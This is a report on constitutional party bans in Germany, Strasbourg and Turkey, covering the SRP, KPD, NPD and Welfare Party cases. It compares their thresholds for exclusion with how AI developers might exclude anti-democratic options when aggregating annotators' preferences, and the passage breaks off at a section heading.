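# Party bans and the threshold for excluding anti-democratic options, from constitutional courts to AI preference aggregation

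## Party bans, thresholds and preference aggregation: the basic ideas

A party ban is a court order that dissolves a political party and forbids successor organisations. Germany, Turkey and other European states have laws that allow such bans. Courts there have had to decide how dangerous a party must be before they may ban it, and in particular whether a party with no prospect of power is dangerous enough.

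In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), seven German judges found that the National Democratic Party (NPD), a small far-right party, wanted to replace the constitutional system with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people and worked systematically towards that end. They still unanimously refused to ban it, because they saw no weighty sign that it could succeed. On that reasoning, the court might ban a stronger party with the same programme.

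Developers of AI systems face a similar choice when they combine many people's preferences into one rule of behaviour. Some people will favour an anti-democratic option, one that would end equal political participation or the basic rights on which it depends. A developer can exclude such an option from the start, or only when it has some chance of winning. No published work seems to have applied party-ban law to this choice, so this report has to make its own argument for the comparison.

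### What a German ban does, and what it requires

Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party in Germany. Under the Federal Constitutional Court Act (1951), the Bundestag (the federal parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) and the Federal Government may apply for a ban. A state government may apply only against a party confined to that state. The Court first hears the party and decides whether the application deserves full proceedings. A ban then needs the votes of two thirds of the members of the responsible Senate, one of the Court's two panels. Each Senate has eight Justices, so a ban takes six votes and three Justices can block it.

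If the application succeeds, the Court declares the party unconstitutional, dissolves it and prohibits substitute organisations. It may also confiscate the party's property for public benefit. Under the *Federal Elections Act*, the party's members in the Bundestag lose their seats. Until the Court has ruled, no authority may act against the party's existence, however hostile the party is to the constitution. If the application fails on the merits, a new application must rely on new facts, which would presumably include a marked rise in the party's strength. By its own account, the Federal Constitutional Court has banned two parties, one in 1952 and one in 1956.

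Article 21 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, contains the substantive test. Its first paragraph guarantees the freedom to found parties. Its second makes an exception for parties that "seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order" or to endanger the German state's survival (*Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, 1949, English text from the Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal returning officer). The evidence must come from the party's aims or its adherents' behaviour.

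The Federal Constitutional Court restated the technical meaning of each part of that sentence in 2017. The free democratic basic order is a narrow core of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A party may campaign for a constitutional monarchy or a centralised state without attacking it. Abolishing the order means removing at least one of these three elements or replacing the order with another system. Undermining it means threatening it noticeably and with sufficient intensity, even without a clear idea of what should replace it. In both cases, an attack on one element is enough, even if the party supports the other two.

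A party's "aims" are its real aims, so a moderate programme does not protect a party whose leaders pursue something else. The acts of a party's executive committee and leading functionaries are generally attributed to it. An ordinary member's words are attributed to the party only if the member spoke in a political context and the party approved or condoned them. For supporters outside the party, the Court generally looks for some party influence over their behaviour or approval of it.

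The verb "seek" (in German *darauf ausgehen*) requires a party to work towards its anti-constitutional aims and not merely hold them. The Court looks for systematic action that amounts to a qualified preparation for undermining or abolishing the order, though the action need not be criminal. Since 2017 it has also required potentiality, meaning specific and weighty indications that the party's success is at least possible. The judges read this requirement into the word "seek". They could hardly have added it as a separate condition, since they held in the same judgment that Article 21(2) has no unwritten conditions.

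The judges also ruled out a separate proportionality test. Once a party meets the conditions for a ban, the Court must ban it and cannot decide that a ban would be excessive. All the restraint in the German law therefore has to come from the conditions, which helps explain why the judges read them so strictly. A 2017 constitutional amendment added a milder sanction, exclusion from state funding for six years, which does not depend on the party's chances of success.

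### The European Convention

A party that loses in a national court can take its case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention has no article on political parties, so the Court treats a ban as a restriction of freedom of association, which Article 11 protects.

Article 11 allows restrictions on conditions that the Federal Constitutional Court summarised from the Strasbourg case law. National law must provide for the ban, and the ban must pursue one of the legitimate aims listed in the article. It must also be necessary in a democratic society, meaning that it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate. This need can arise from the party's aims, if they are incompatible with fundamental democratic principles, or from its means, above all violence. A state does not have to wait until the party has taken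 power and begun to carry out its programme, but the European Court has spoken of a danger that is "sufficiently established and imminent". How strictly to read "imminent" is disputed. The German judges held that it does not require the party to be close to success.

Article 17, by contrast, provides that nothing in the Convention gives a state, group or person a right to do anything aimed at destroying the rights in it. According to the *Guide on Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), written by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, the purpose is to stop totalitarian or extremist groups from exploiting Convention rights for their own ends. Judges sometimes apply the article directly and sometimes use it only to help interpret other articles. Its wording refers to the aim of an activity and contains no test of whether the activity could succeed. The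 article also binds governments, which may not use the Convention to limit anyone's rights, including those of their opponents, further than the Convention permits.

### Militant democracy

All these provisions rest on the doctrine of militant democracy, which holds that a democracy may restrict the political freedom of those who would abolish it. The framers of the Basic Law included it after the Weimar Republic, whose open party system had given the National Socialists a route to power. The Federal Constitutional Court summarizes the doctrine as "No absolute freedom for the enemies of freedom". The NPD objected that the people are always right, so excluding a whole political tendency violates popular sovereignty. The court answered that the Basic Law does not guarantee the freedom to abolish the conditions of freedom. But it accepted much of the concern behind the objection, describing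 a ban as an exception that curtails democracy and should be used with restraint, and open debate as the most effective weapon against totalitarian ideas. The European Court of Human Rights uses a similar phrase, "democracy capable of defending itself".

### Five things that "threshold" can mean

Lawyers and engineers both speak of a threshold for exclusion, and the word can refer to at least five different quantities.

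- Content of the aims: a party that would replace parliament with referendums stays within the German core, while one that wants a one-party state leaves it.
- Conduct: a party that professes an anti-democratic aim in its pamphlets has done less than one that organises, year after year, to bring it about.
- Probability of success: the NPD won 1.3 per cent of the second votes, the votes for party lists, in the federal election of 2013.
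- Nearness in time: according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), Turkey's Welfare Party had entered government almost eleven months before a prosecutor applied to dissolve it.
- Severity of harm: to end elections for good is worse than to postpone one local election by a year.

In the narrower sense, an exclusion threshold is a level of probability, nearness or severity above which an option or preference is excluded. Content and conduct determine whether an option could be excluded at all.

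Probability and nearness are easy to confuse. An opinion poll of January 1997 put Turkey's Welfare Party at 38 per cent if an election were held immediately, and suggested that it might reach 67 per cent at the general election due about four years later. Because the larger success was also further away, a judge concerned with nearness could read the poll in the opposite way from a judge concerned with probability.

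Probability and severity can also be traded off against each other, for example by multiplying them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of size 10,000 then weighs the same as an even chance of a harm of size 20, since both come to 10. On this method, a grave enough aim justifies exclusion at almost any probability above zero. The German court instead required a minimum potential for success, however grave the party's aims. The NPD's aims were about as grave as any that Article 21(2) covers, but the court declined to ban the party because it saw no weighty sign that it might succeed.

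### How an AI system combines preferences

Preference aggregation is any procedure that combines many people's preferences into one result, called the aggregate. In an election, a counting rule turns ballots into a parliament, while in an AI system, an aggregation rule turns individual judgments into a policy or a pattern of model behaviour.

The same preferences can produce different outcomes, depending on the rule used to combine them. Suppose ten people score two policies from 0 to 10. Six give the first policy 6 points and the second 5, while the other four give the first 0 and the second 10. The first policy wins a majority vote by six to four, but the second wins if the scores are added up, by 70 points to 36.

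Most people who shape a language model in this way compare answers rather than cast ballots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every answer a score. In the standard version, if one answer scores *a* and another scores *b*, the predicted share of people who prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). If the scores are equal, the predicted split is even. If the first answer leads by two points, about 88 per cent of people are predicted to prefer it. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

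If annotators want the same thing and differ only through slips of attention, the score estimates a shared judgment, but if they want different things, it becomes a collective decision. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers who use standard methods make this decision implicitly, because the methods treat disagreement as noise around a common truth. Under idealised conditions, these methods rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, so developers are in effect choosing a voting rule even if they have never thought about voting.

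In an election, the ballot paper lists a few parties, each with a name, a programme and officers who can answer for it in court. But a language model can give an effectively unlimited number of answers, and annotators see only a small sample of them. Before developers can exclude an anti-democratic option, they have to specify which differently worded answers count as that option.

### Removing an option, a preference or a person

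Suppose an annotator makes 500 comparisons and, in three of them, favours an answer that would take the vote away from a religious minority. A developer who objects to that outcome can respond in at least three ways.

The developer can remove the option, so that the system never recommends disenfranchisement, however many people prefer it. All 500 comparisons can still count as evidence about other answers. Alternatively, the developer can remove the stated preference by deleting the three comparisons. The option could then still win if enough other people support it. The harshest course is to remove the person and discard all 500 comparisons, including those about recipes and tax law.

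German law distinguishes between excluding an option and excluding a voter. A party ban removes an organisation from the ballot but leaves its voters on the electoral register. The Bundeswahlleiterin's *Federal Elections Act* (1993) gives the vote to Germans aged eighteen or over who meet its residence rules, unless a judicial decision disqualifies the individual, and dissolving a party is not such a decision. Voters of a banned party lose their first choice, and the representatives they elected to the Bundestag lose their seats. They may still vote for any remaining party, and their votes count equally in every later election.

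The 2017 judges insisted that Article 21(2) prohibits organisations, not opinions, so voters may still want what the banned party wanted.

Article 18 of the Basic Law sets out a separate procedure against individuals, under which those who abuse certain basic rights to fight the free democratic basic order forfeit those rights. Under the Federal Constitutional Court Act, the Court may also deny them the right to vote and stand for election for as long as the forfeiture lasts. After two years, it may shorten or cancel a long forfeiture on request. The study *Rights and Wrongs under the ECHR* describes Article 18 as little more than a prominent political warning, because Germany relies on other instruments regarded as less far-reaching.

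The order of severity in German law is consistent with the doctrine's own principles. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court counted arbitrarily excluding individuals from forming the political will, even temporarily, among the ideas incompatible with the free democratic basic order. A developer who discards all of an annotator's input because of three comparisons comes much closer to such exclusion than one who removes a single outcome from the list.

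## The Socialist Reich Party and Communist Party bans, 1952 and 1956

The two parties that the Federal Constitutional Court has banned differed greatly in strength. The Socialist Reich Party (SRP), a neo-Nazi party, had won 11 per cent in a state election the year before its ban in 1952. The Communist Party of Germany (KPD) had lost more than half its share of the vote and all its seats in the Bundestag by the time of its ban in 1956. The Court applied the same provision of the Basic Law to both. In the KPD case, it held that a party can be banned even if it has no prospect of achieving its aims.

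### The Socialist Reich Party

Radical nationalists who had fallen out with a small conservative party founded the SRP in October 1949. Wamhof (2026), in *Wesensverwandt mit der NSDAP*, puts its membership at an estimated 10,000, more than two thirds of them in the northern state of Lower Saxony. The party had its best result there in May 1951, with 11 per cent of the vote and 16 seats, four of them won directly in constituencies. It reached 30 per cent in some local districts, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources. Some historians therefore describe it as a regional party, but Wamhof assumes that it would have done well in other states too without the ban.

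The SRP's leaders came from the middle ranks of the Nazi state. The chairman, Fritz Dorls, had joined the Nazi party (NSDAP) in 1929. Gerhard Krüger, the chief ideologue, had joined in 1928 and become a colonel in the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force. August Finke, who ran the Lower Saxony branch, had been a lieutenant colonel in the SS. The best-known member was Otto Ernst Remer, an officer who helped put down the attempted coup against Hitler on 20 July 1944. The SRP advertised its resemblance to the NSDAP. Its rallies, which drew thousands in parts of rural northern Germany, had uniformed stewards, a black eagle on red flags and a march associated with Hitler's entrances. Wamhof quotes a functionary who claimed that the SRP had "the same blood group" as the NSDAP.

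The Federal Government declared the Socialist Reich Party (SRP) hostile to the state in September 1950, before the Federal Constitutional Court existed, and applied for a ban in November 1951, shortly after the Court began work. The SRP's leaders tried to pre-empt the judgment by announcing the party's "voluntary" dissolution on 12 September 1952, according to the German archives' portal Archivportal-D. The Court declared this dissolution void because a few authoritarian officials had decided it alone, and the Basic Law requires parties to organise themselves democratically. The Court then dissolved the party on 23 October 1952.

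To do so the judges had to say what the free democratic basic order was, since the Basic Law uses the phrase without defining it. They described an order that excludes all rule by force and arbitrary power. It rests on the rule of law, on the people's self-determination through the majority of the day, and on freedom and equality. Then they listed its minimum contents:

- respect for the human rights in the Basic Law, above all the right to life and free development
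- popular sovereignty
- the separation of powers
- the responsibility of the government
- the lawfulness of administration
- the independence of the courts
- the multi-party principle
- equal opportunities for all parties.

This list is longer and more institutional than the three elements of 2017. Parliament had put a similar list into the Criminal Code in August 1951, in a statute on political offences, so the same set of principles served both to prosecute people and to ban parties. Critics have complained that the judges borrowed from that statute without saying so.

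### How the Court proved the party's aims

The Court held ten days of oral hearings, and its appraisal of the evidence fills 60 of the judgment's 98 pages. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Press Release No. 59/1952* (1952) summarizes the appraisal in full, beginning with a theory of how people overthrow a modern state. They wear it down from within through many hostile acts, each of which looks minor or even legal on its own, and seldom start with open violence. They may swear loyalty to the constitution, as Hitler did, and publish a programme that conceals their aims.

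If that is right, a party's programme is poor evidence compared with the behaviour of its adherents. The SRP's programme was vague. Wamhof finds that it professed support for the rule of law and for freedom of opinion, religion and conscience, and contained much less of the antisemitism common in the party's daily life. The judges thought it too noncommittal to reveal much about the party's real aims, and read it in the light of what leading officials said elsewhere.

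This method is dangerous because a party cannot use its programme to clear itself if a moderate one can count as camouflage. In the SRP's case, the judges had firmer evidence in the party's own correspondence, seized from its offices. The letters showed that officials treated a Nazi past and a continuing commitment to Nazi ideas as the normal qualification for party office, and usually as a sufficient one. Applicants boasted that their views had not changed. The party had destroyed incriminating material on a large scale before the Court could order searches, so the judges gave what survived particular weight.

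The Court also used the SRP's internal organisation as evidence. Leaders generally appointed officials instead of letting members elect them, and they expelled members arbitrarily, sometimes by dissolving entire regional associations. In a letter of 25 December 1950, the party leader wrote that he wanted to build the apparatus on the principles of an officer corps. The judges inferred that the SRP, like the NSDAP, would transfer its own structure to the state as soon as it came to power; the Humanistische Union's *Parteiverbote in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* quotes the passage.

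The inference would be weak if it rested on hierarchy alone, since many firms and churches are run from the top without anyone supposing that their members want to abolish elections. But a party exists to govern, and the SRP had copied the organisation of the Nazi Party, whose leaders had imposed their structure on the German state less than twenty years earlier. The judges also relied on evidence that the SRP disputed the other parties' right to exist and fought to remove them from political life. The SRP honoured as martyrs a group of Nazis condemned to death at Nuremberg, one of whom had admitted to commanding the killing of more than 90,000 Jews.

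### The lost seats

At the time, neither the Basic Law nor the Federal Constitutional Court Act specified what should happen to a banned party's deputies. The Court ruled that they lost their seats and that nobody from the party's lists could replace them. It reasoned from the idea behind Article 21 that the ban procedure was meant to remove the party's ideas themselves from the formation of the political will, and that deputies who stayed in parliament would go on representing those ideas.

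That is a more ambitious purpose than the one the Court claimed in 2017, when it said that a ban targets organisations, not opinions. The ban also affected representation in Lower Saxony, where the Socialist Reich Party's 16 seats, about a tenth of the state parliament, lapsed. Its voters had no representative they had chosen until the next election.

In Bremen, there were disputes over whether the bans applied retroactively and whether they affected city council seats. The BHE, a party for refugees and expellees, argued that votes cast for the SRP before its ban were void because the party had already been unconstitutional on election day. The counter-argument, recorded in a case before the state's constitutional court (Staatsgerichtshof Bremen, 1953), was that the judgment had changed the legal position and could take effect only once it was pronounced. After the KPD ban, the same court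 had to decide whether communist deputies kept their seats in the Bremen assembly, whose members could sit both as the state parliament and as the city council. It held that they lost their seats in the state parliament but kept those in the city council (Staatsgerichtshof Bremen, 1957).

### Whether the SRP's chances mattered

The Court's summary of its reasons contains no membership figure, election result or estimate of what the SRP might achieve. The evidence concerns the party's character and aims. The judges came closest to discussing its prospects in their remark about transferring the party's structure to the state once it was in power, but there they considered only what would follow if it won.

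The theory of gradual subversion helps to explain the omission, because an observer in the middle of such a revolution will tend to underestimate how far it has progressed. The judges also saw the party as a direct successor of the NSDAP and called it a classic case for Article 21(2). They had little reason to discuss a weaker party with the same aims, because nobody was asking them to ban one.

The SRP would have struggled to argue that it was harmless. It had won more than a tenth of the vote in a large state within two years of its founding, and it was recruiting from among millions of former Nazi Party members, soldiers and expellees. A court that required some possibility of success could well have reached the same result. The SRP judgment therefore shows only that the Court did not consider the party's chances of success, and the judges did not say whether they should until the KPD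 case.

### The Communist Party's long case

The Federal Government applied for a ban on the KPD on 22 November 1951, days after its application against the SRP. The SRP case took about eleven months and the KPD case four years and nine months. The KPD hearings ran only from 23 November 1954 to 14 July 1955 (German History in Documents and Images, *Verdict of the Federal Constitutional Court Banning the KPD*), and the judgment followed on 17 August 1956.

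The KPD shrank during those years. It won 5.7 per cent of the vote and 15 seats in the first Bundestag election in 1949, but only 2.2 per cent, about 600,000 votes, and no seats in 1953. When the hearings opened, it had no deputies in the federal parliament, though it still had some in a few states, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Communists banned!*.

The historian Dominik Rigoll argues, in an essay in Hüttner and Kritidis's *Das KPD-Verbot 1956*, that for a long time the Court did not want to ban the KPD at all. But the government kept its application in place. In the closing reasons, printed in German History in Documents and Images' *Das Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zum Verbot der KPD*, the judges held that they therefore had to decide the application on the law, and that whether a ban was politically wise was a matter for the applicant. This matters for what the Court said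 about the party's chances, because judges who see a party's prospects as a political forecast will be inclined to leave them to the politicians who choose whether to apply.

The KPD case was also part of the Cold War, as the party's sister party ruled East Germany and West Germany was only partly sovereign until 1955. In *Recht im Kalten Krieg*, Gehrig describes both bans as products of the rivalry between the two German states and argues that the Court used the cases to define the new republic's political system. The Court first used the phrase "militant democracy" (*streitbare Demokratie*) in the KPD judgment.

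### An actively combative, aggressive attitude

The government had argued largely from doctrine. In its application, reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, it maintained that putting the KPD's theory into practice meant impairing or abolishing the free democratic basic order. The party's defenders replied that the government was putting Marxism-Leninism on trial, even though the Basic Law protects the freedom of science. They added that Article 21(2) exists to give parties more protection than other organisations, so it could not forbid a party to hold a theory that any individual was free to hold.

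The Court accepted part of this. The judges wrote that they were not deciding whether Marxism-Leninism as a body of theory was unconstitutional, and they did not hold the profession of a scientific doctrine against the party. A party does not become unconstitutional merely by refusing to recognise the highest principles of the free democratic basic order. It must also have an actively combative, aggressive attitude towards the existing order, intending to disrupt its working and eventually to remove it.

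This was the Court's reading of the word "seek", and it was the main restraint on party bans until 2017. A party met the test if an intention to fight the free democratic basic order, permanently and as a matter of principle, governed its political course. The judges did not require a concrete undertaking, as the crime of high treason does. A circle that studies Lenin and expects capitalism to collapse by itself would stay within the law, while a party that stores weapons for a rising would be far outside it, and its members would face a criminal trial anyway. The test matters most for the many parties that could fall between these, which publish, campaign and organise against the system without a date or a plan for its overthrow.

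The Court placed the KPD in that space and ruled against it. Part of the evidence was the party's own call for the "revolutionary overthrow of the Adenauer regime", meaning the government of Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, which it made after a change in the Bundestag's rules ended its status as a parliamentary group. The judges found that the party was hostile to the constitutional order and that its belief in a dictatorship of the proletariat was incompatible with that order.

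Other evidence was more doubtful. The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties organisation, lists criticism of West German rearmament first among the accusations against the party. Many Social Democrats and churchgoers opposed rearmament too. The Court could answer that it considered the campaign as part of a larger pattern, in line with its theory of revolution by small steps. But a judge who has already decided on the pattern can fit almost any opposition policy into it. The word "attitude" does not help much, since it means something halfway between a belief and an act.

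Meier takes this criticism furthest in *Wie weiter mit dem Parteiverbot*. He argues that German law demands loyal convictions from parties as well as lawful conduct, and he observes that a sack of repulsive quotations lies at the centre of every application for a ban. This is slightly unfair as a description of the KPD test, because the judges required more than quotations about the final goal, but most of the proof did come from quotations.

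### Banning a party that cannot win

The Court held that a party may be unconstitutional even if, as far as anyone can judge, it has no prospect of achieving its anti-constitutional aim in the foreseeable future (volume 5 of its reports, p. 143). The KPD therefore could not defend itself by pointing to its weak election results. The Court kept to this rule until the NPD judgment of 2017.

The rule rests partly on the text of Article 21(2), which does not mention a party's chances, and a party can seek something it has no chance of getting. The stronger argument is that a ban is a preventive measure. If a court waits until a party is able to abolish democracy, the party may also be able to abolish the court, and any requirement that success be probable pushes the decision closer to that point.

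German history supports this argument. An electoral list of Hitler's followers and their allies won 6.5 per cent of the vote in May 1924. They fell to 3 per cent that December, and the NSDAP won 2.6 per cent in May 1928. A court assessing the party's prospects that summer would have seen a small party in decline, much like the KPD of 1953. The NSDAP then won 18.3 per cent in September 1930 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932. It is doubtful that judges can reliably tell a harmless fringe party from a dangerous one, because it is unclear what they should have noticed in 1928.

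The speed of the courts also matters. If someone had applied to ban the Nazi Party on the day of the 1928 election and the case had taken as long as the KPD's, the judgment would have come in mid-February 1933, about two weeks after Hitler became chancellor. At the speed of the SRP case, it would have come in April 1929. An application in September 1930, when the danger became obvious, would have been decided in time only at the faster speed.

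But the rule fits badly with the fact that the Weimar authorities had already banned the NSDAP, after Hitler's failed putsch in November 1923. Hitler refounded it in February 1925. Banning the party while it was small did not prevent the later catastrophe, because the state neither kept the ban in place nor dealt with the people involved. If Weimar has a lesson, it is at least as much about the will to act against a movement as about when the law allows action.

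The 1956 rule allows a ban even on a party with no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. Its best defence is that the foreseeable future is short, so a ban insures against forecasting errors. But the government could instead watch the party and apply for a ban later if it grows. Compared with waiting, an early ban protects only against a party becoming dangerous faster than the government and the Court can react. This was a remote possibility for the KPD in 1956. Its vote had fallen for years, a five per cent hurdle kept it out of the Bundestag, and the government could have brought a new application based on new facts.

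The Court's rule is needed only to ban parties that can neither win power, even with foreign help, nor do real damage without it. A defender of the rule might say that electoral victory is the wrong measure. Article 21(2) also covers parties that seek to *undermine* the free democratic basic order, and a party can do that by intimidating opponents or paralysing public debate without ever governing. The KPD also had a communist state next door and the Soviet Union behind it. These are serious points, but they do not support the rule. A party that can do real damage without winning, or can win with foreign help, has some prospect of success, and a court can find that it does.

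The remaining argument for the SRP ban is its value as a declaration. The Federal Constitutional Court wrote in its press release on the SRP that the judgment proved the young democracy was "alive rather than an empty vessel". Hansen (2007), in *Die Sozialistische Reichspartei*, likewise sees the ban as a demonstration that the government would not tolerate a revival of Nazism. Seven years after the Holocaust, the state had good reason to demonstrate this. It is less clear that a state should dissolve a party of 600,000 voters to make a point it could make in a speech or at the ballot box.

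The Court made a concession that fits poorly with the need for a preventive ban. The KPD had objected that its dissolution would obstruct German reunification, since no all-German election could exclude the communists. The Court answered that the ban did not legally prevent a communist party from being readmitted for such elections. It was thus willing to ban the party while it was weak, yet contemplate its return in the elections where a communist party, with a ruling apparatus in the East, would have been strongest.

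The argument from prevention therefore does not fully support the 1956 rule. It is a good reason not to make a government wait until a party is close to power, but a much weaker reason to ignore the party's chances altogether.

### The complaint to Strasbourg

The KPD and two of its former leaders, Max Reimann and Walter Fisch, complained in February 1957 to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time screened complaints before they could reach the European Court. They relied on the freedoms of conscience, expression and association in Articles 9, 10 and 11 of the Convention. The Commission's *Decision by the Commission on the Admissibility of Application No. 250/57* (1957) ruled against them on 20 July.

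The Commission did not examine whether the ban was necessary in a democratic society, because it regarded Article 17, which denies anyone a right to destroy the rights of others, as the more general provision. It found that the KPD aimed, by its own statements, to establish a socialist-communist system through proletarian revolution and the dictatorship of the proletariat, and that it still upheld these principles. The Commission reasoned that a dictatorship, even as a transitional stage, would destroy many Convention rights. It therefore concluded that the party's organisation and operation were themselves an activity aimed at destroying those rights, and that the party could not invoke the Convention to defend that activity.

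The Commission held that even if the party were now seeking power only by constitutional means, this would not show that it had given up its traditional objectives. The Commission did not mention the party's size, its votes or its chances of gaining power.

This was a lower bar than the German one, because the Federal Constitutional Court had required an actively combative, aggressive attitude in addition to the aim. Under the Commission's reasoning, a party with the wrong aim engaged in the forbidden activity merely by continuing to exist. The Commission also took its evidence of the party's aims from the German judgment, so it did not independently check the facts. The decision shows that a ban on a party with no prospect of success could once survive review in Strasbourg, but it gives no reason why such a ban should survive, because the Commission never considered whether the ban was necessary.

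### After the bans

On the day of the KPD judgment, police in Düsseldorf occupied the publishing house of the party's newspaper, according to a captioned photograph in German History in Documents and Images. Individuals faced heavier consequences. The jurist Alexander von Brünneck, who published the standard study of these prosecutions in 1978, estimated that the West German authorities opened about 125,000 investigations against communists and their supposed helpers between 1951 and 1968. The courts convicted some 6,000 to 7,000 people. On these figures, about one investigation in twenty ended in a conviction, so most of those affected went through searches, questioning or the loss of a job without being convicted.

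The ban did not cause all of this, since prosecutors had already been using the political offences of 1951 for five years when the Court ruled. The ban added the offence of carrying on a dissolved party, and courts then had to decide who was doing so. In one case from the late 1950s, a criminal court refused to treat a convinced communist as continuing the KPD merely because he had handed out its leaflets. The prosecution had not shown that he belonged to the illegal organisation. In March 1961 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state could not punish people for having worked for a party before its ban.

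Former communists also stood for election in voters' associations, and the authorities had to decide whether these were substitute organisations. According to the Federal Administrative Court, much depended on who the candidates were, and on whether those with a prospect of being elected were wholly or mainly former KPD members. The chance of winning a seat, which had been irrelevant to the ban on the party, therefore helped determine whether an association was a substitute for it.

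The effect on the far right was less visible. Attempts to continue the SRP in local associations and alliances failed, and the SRP officials who moved to another nationalist party, the DRP, brought it no electoral success. Wamhof reports that the organised far right stayed insignificant through the 1950s and that fear of further bans shaped its style until the early 1970s. It is hard to say how much of this the ban caused, because the economy also grew rapidly in those years and the larger parties worked hard to absorb the SRP's potential voters. The effect did not last, as the NPD, founded in 1964, soon entered seven state parliaments with between 5.8 and 9.8 per cent of the vote, not far below the SRP's best result.

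In 1968 parliament narrowed the law on political offences and passed an amnesty. That September, after KPD functionaries had sounded out the justice minister, communists founded the German Communist Party (DKP). Many of them came from the banned party, but they presented the DKP as a new party, so it was not classed as a forbidden substitute. It won 0.3 per cent in the federal election of 1972. No government ever applied for a ban, although under the 1956 rule, which was still in force, the DKP's weakness would have been no defence. Because the Court had declined to judge how dangerous a party was, those who decide whether to apply for a ban made that judgement for the next half-century.

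## The Welfare Party at the European Court of Human Rights, 2001 and 2003

The European Commission of Human Rights accepted the KPD ban in 1957 without asking whether the party could ever have won power. The European Court of Human Rights had to address that question in the case of Turkey's Welfare Party, which had led the government until a few months before its ban. A Chamber of seven judges upheld the ban by four votes to three in July 2001. All seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, upheld it in February 2003. In three earlier Turkish cases, all about small, new parties, the Court had found that the ban violated the Convention.

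### From town halls to government

Refah Partisi, the Welfare Party, was founded in July 1983. Its chairman, Necmettin Erbakan, was an engineer who had led a succession of Islamist parties. Moe (2003), in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*, describes these politicians as immoderate in rhetoric but pragmatic in office, and notes that they had already governed in coalition with both centre-left and centre-right parties. The European Court of Human Rights recorded Refah's rise as follows.

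| Date | Kind of evidence | Refah's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| March 1989 | local elections | about 10% |
| 1991 | general election | 16.88% |
| December 1995 | general election | about 22% |
| November 1996 | local elections | about 35% |
| January 1997 | poll, if a general election took place then | 38% |
| January 1997 | same poll, forecast for the election about four years later | 67% |

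The 1995 election made Refah the largest party in parliament. The Court says it won 158 of 450 seats, but the 450 appears to be a mistake. The Assembly had 550 seats by then, and the Chamber wrote that Refah's 157 deputies at the time of the ban held "nearly a third" of them.

On 28 June 1996 Refah formed a coalition with the centre-right True Path Party, and Erbakan became prime minister. His government took some symbolic steps that angered secular Turks, such as changing civil servants' working hours during Ramadan, but it introduced no religious legislation. According to Moe, it even had to preside over closer military-industrial cooperation with Israel and cuts to religious education. It left office peacefully in the summer of 1997 after losing its majority, apparently under pressure from the military leadership. The military had staged three coups since the 1940s and saw itself as the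 guardian of secularism.

On 21 May 1997 the chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to dissolve Refah as a "centre" of activities against the secular republic. The court dissolved the party on 16 January 1998, transferred its assets to the Treasury, and barred Erbakan and five other politicians from party office for five years. Two judges, Haşim Kılıç and Sacit Adalı, dissented. They thought that a party that does not support violence should be able to take part in politics, even if its ideas shock people.

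The legal basis for the ban was shaky. Under the law on political parties, a party became a centre of anti-secular activity only if it refused to expel members whom a court had convicted. But parliament had repealed the crime of anti-secular activity in 1991, so courts could no longer convict members of it. The Constitutional Court removed this obstacle on 9 January 1998, a week before the ban, by declaring the provision void, and then applied the constitution directly. Refah complained that nobody could have foreseen this. The Grand Chamber answered that the constitution ranks above ordinary law, and that Refah's leaders were experienced politicians who had taken part in the 1995 parliamentary debate on the discrepancy between the two. Moe, however, asks whether the leaders might reasonably have assumed that the power to ban had become dormant, as constitutional provisions sometimes do.

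### Two conditions, and a right to act early

The Grand Chamber held that a party may campaign for a change in the law or the constitution if its means are legal and democratic and the change is itself compatible with fundamental democratic principles. A party whose leaders incite violence, or whose policy fails to respect democracy or aims to destroy it, cannot claim the Convention's protection against penalties imposed for that reason.

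The Chamber had been stricter in *Case of Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2001). It had required a party's means to be legal "in every respect" and had withheld protection from any party whose policy broke "one or more of the rules of democracy". The Grand Chamber's wording was softer, but two of its members, Judges Ress and Rozakis, still had concerns. They wrote separately that a party should not be dissolved for minor offences by its members, and that campaigning to change a particular right is not necessarily an attack on democracy.

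These conditions concern a party's aims and means. The Grand Chamber considered the party's chances of taking power only in deciding when a state may act. A state need not wait until the party is in power, but national courts must first have established a sufficient and imminent danger after detailed scrutiny. The state may then "reasonably forestall" an anti-democratic policy before the party takes concrete steps that could endanger civil peace or democracy.

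The judges justified this power of preventive intervention by the state's duty under Article 1 of the Convention to secure everyone's rights, which can include protecting people from private organisations. Because parties exist to govern, a state may require them to respect those rights and not to propose a programme that contradicts democratic principles. The Grand Chamber did not hold that a state breaches the Convention by tolerating such a party, although one could try to build that claim on the same argument.

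To decide whether a ban meets a pressing social need, the Court then asks three questions:

1. Is there plausible evidence that the risk to democracy is sufficiently imminent?
2. Are the acts and speeches of leaders and members attributable to the whole party?
3. Do those acts and speeches together give a clear picture of a model of society that is incompatible with democracy?

The Court also considers the historical context, including, in this case, Turkey's interest in preserving secularism. Only the first question contains an exclusion threshold in the narrower sense, and its standard of proof, "plausible evidence", is modest. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Grand Chamber required "convincing and compelling reasons" for any ban and allowed national authorities only a limited margin of appreciation (room for their own judgement).

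### Votes, a poll and a forecast

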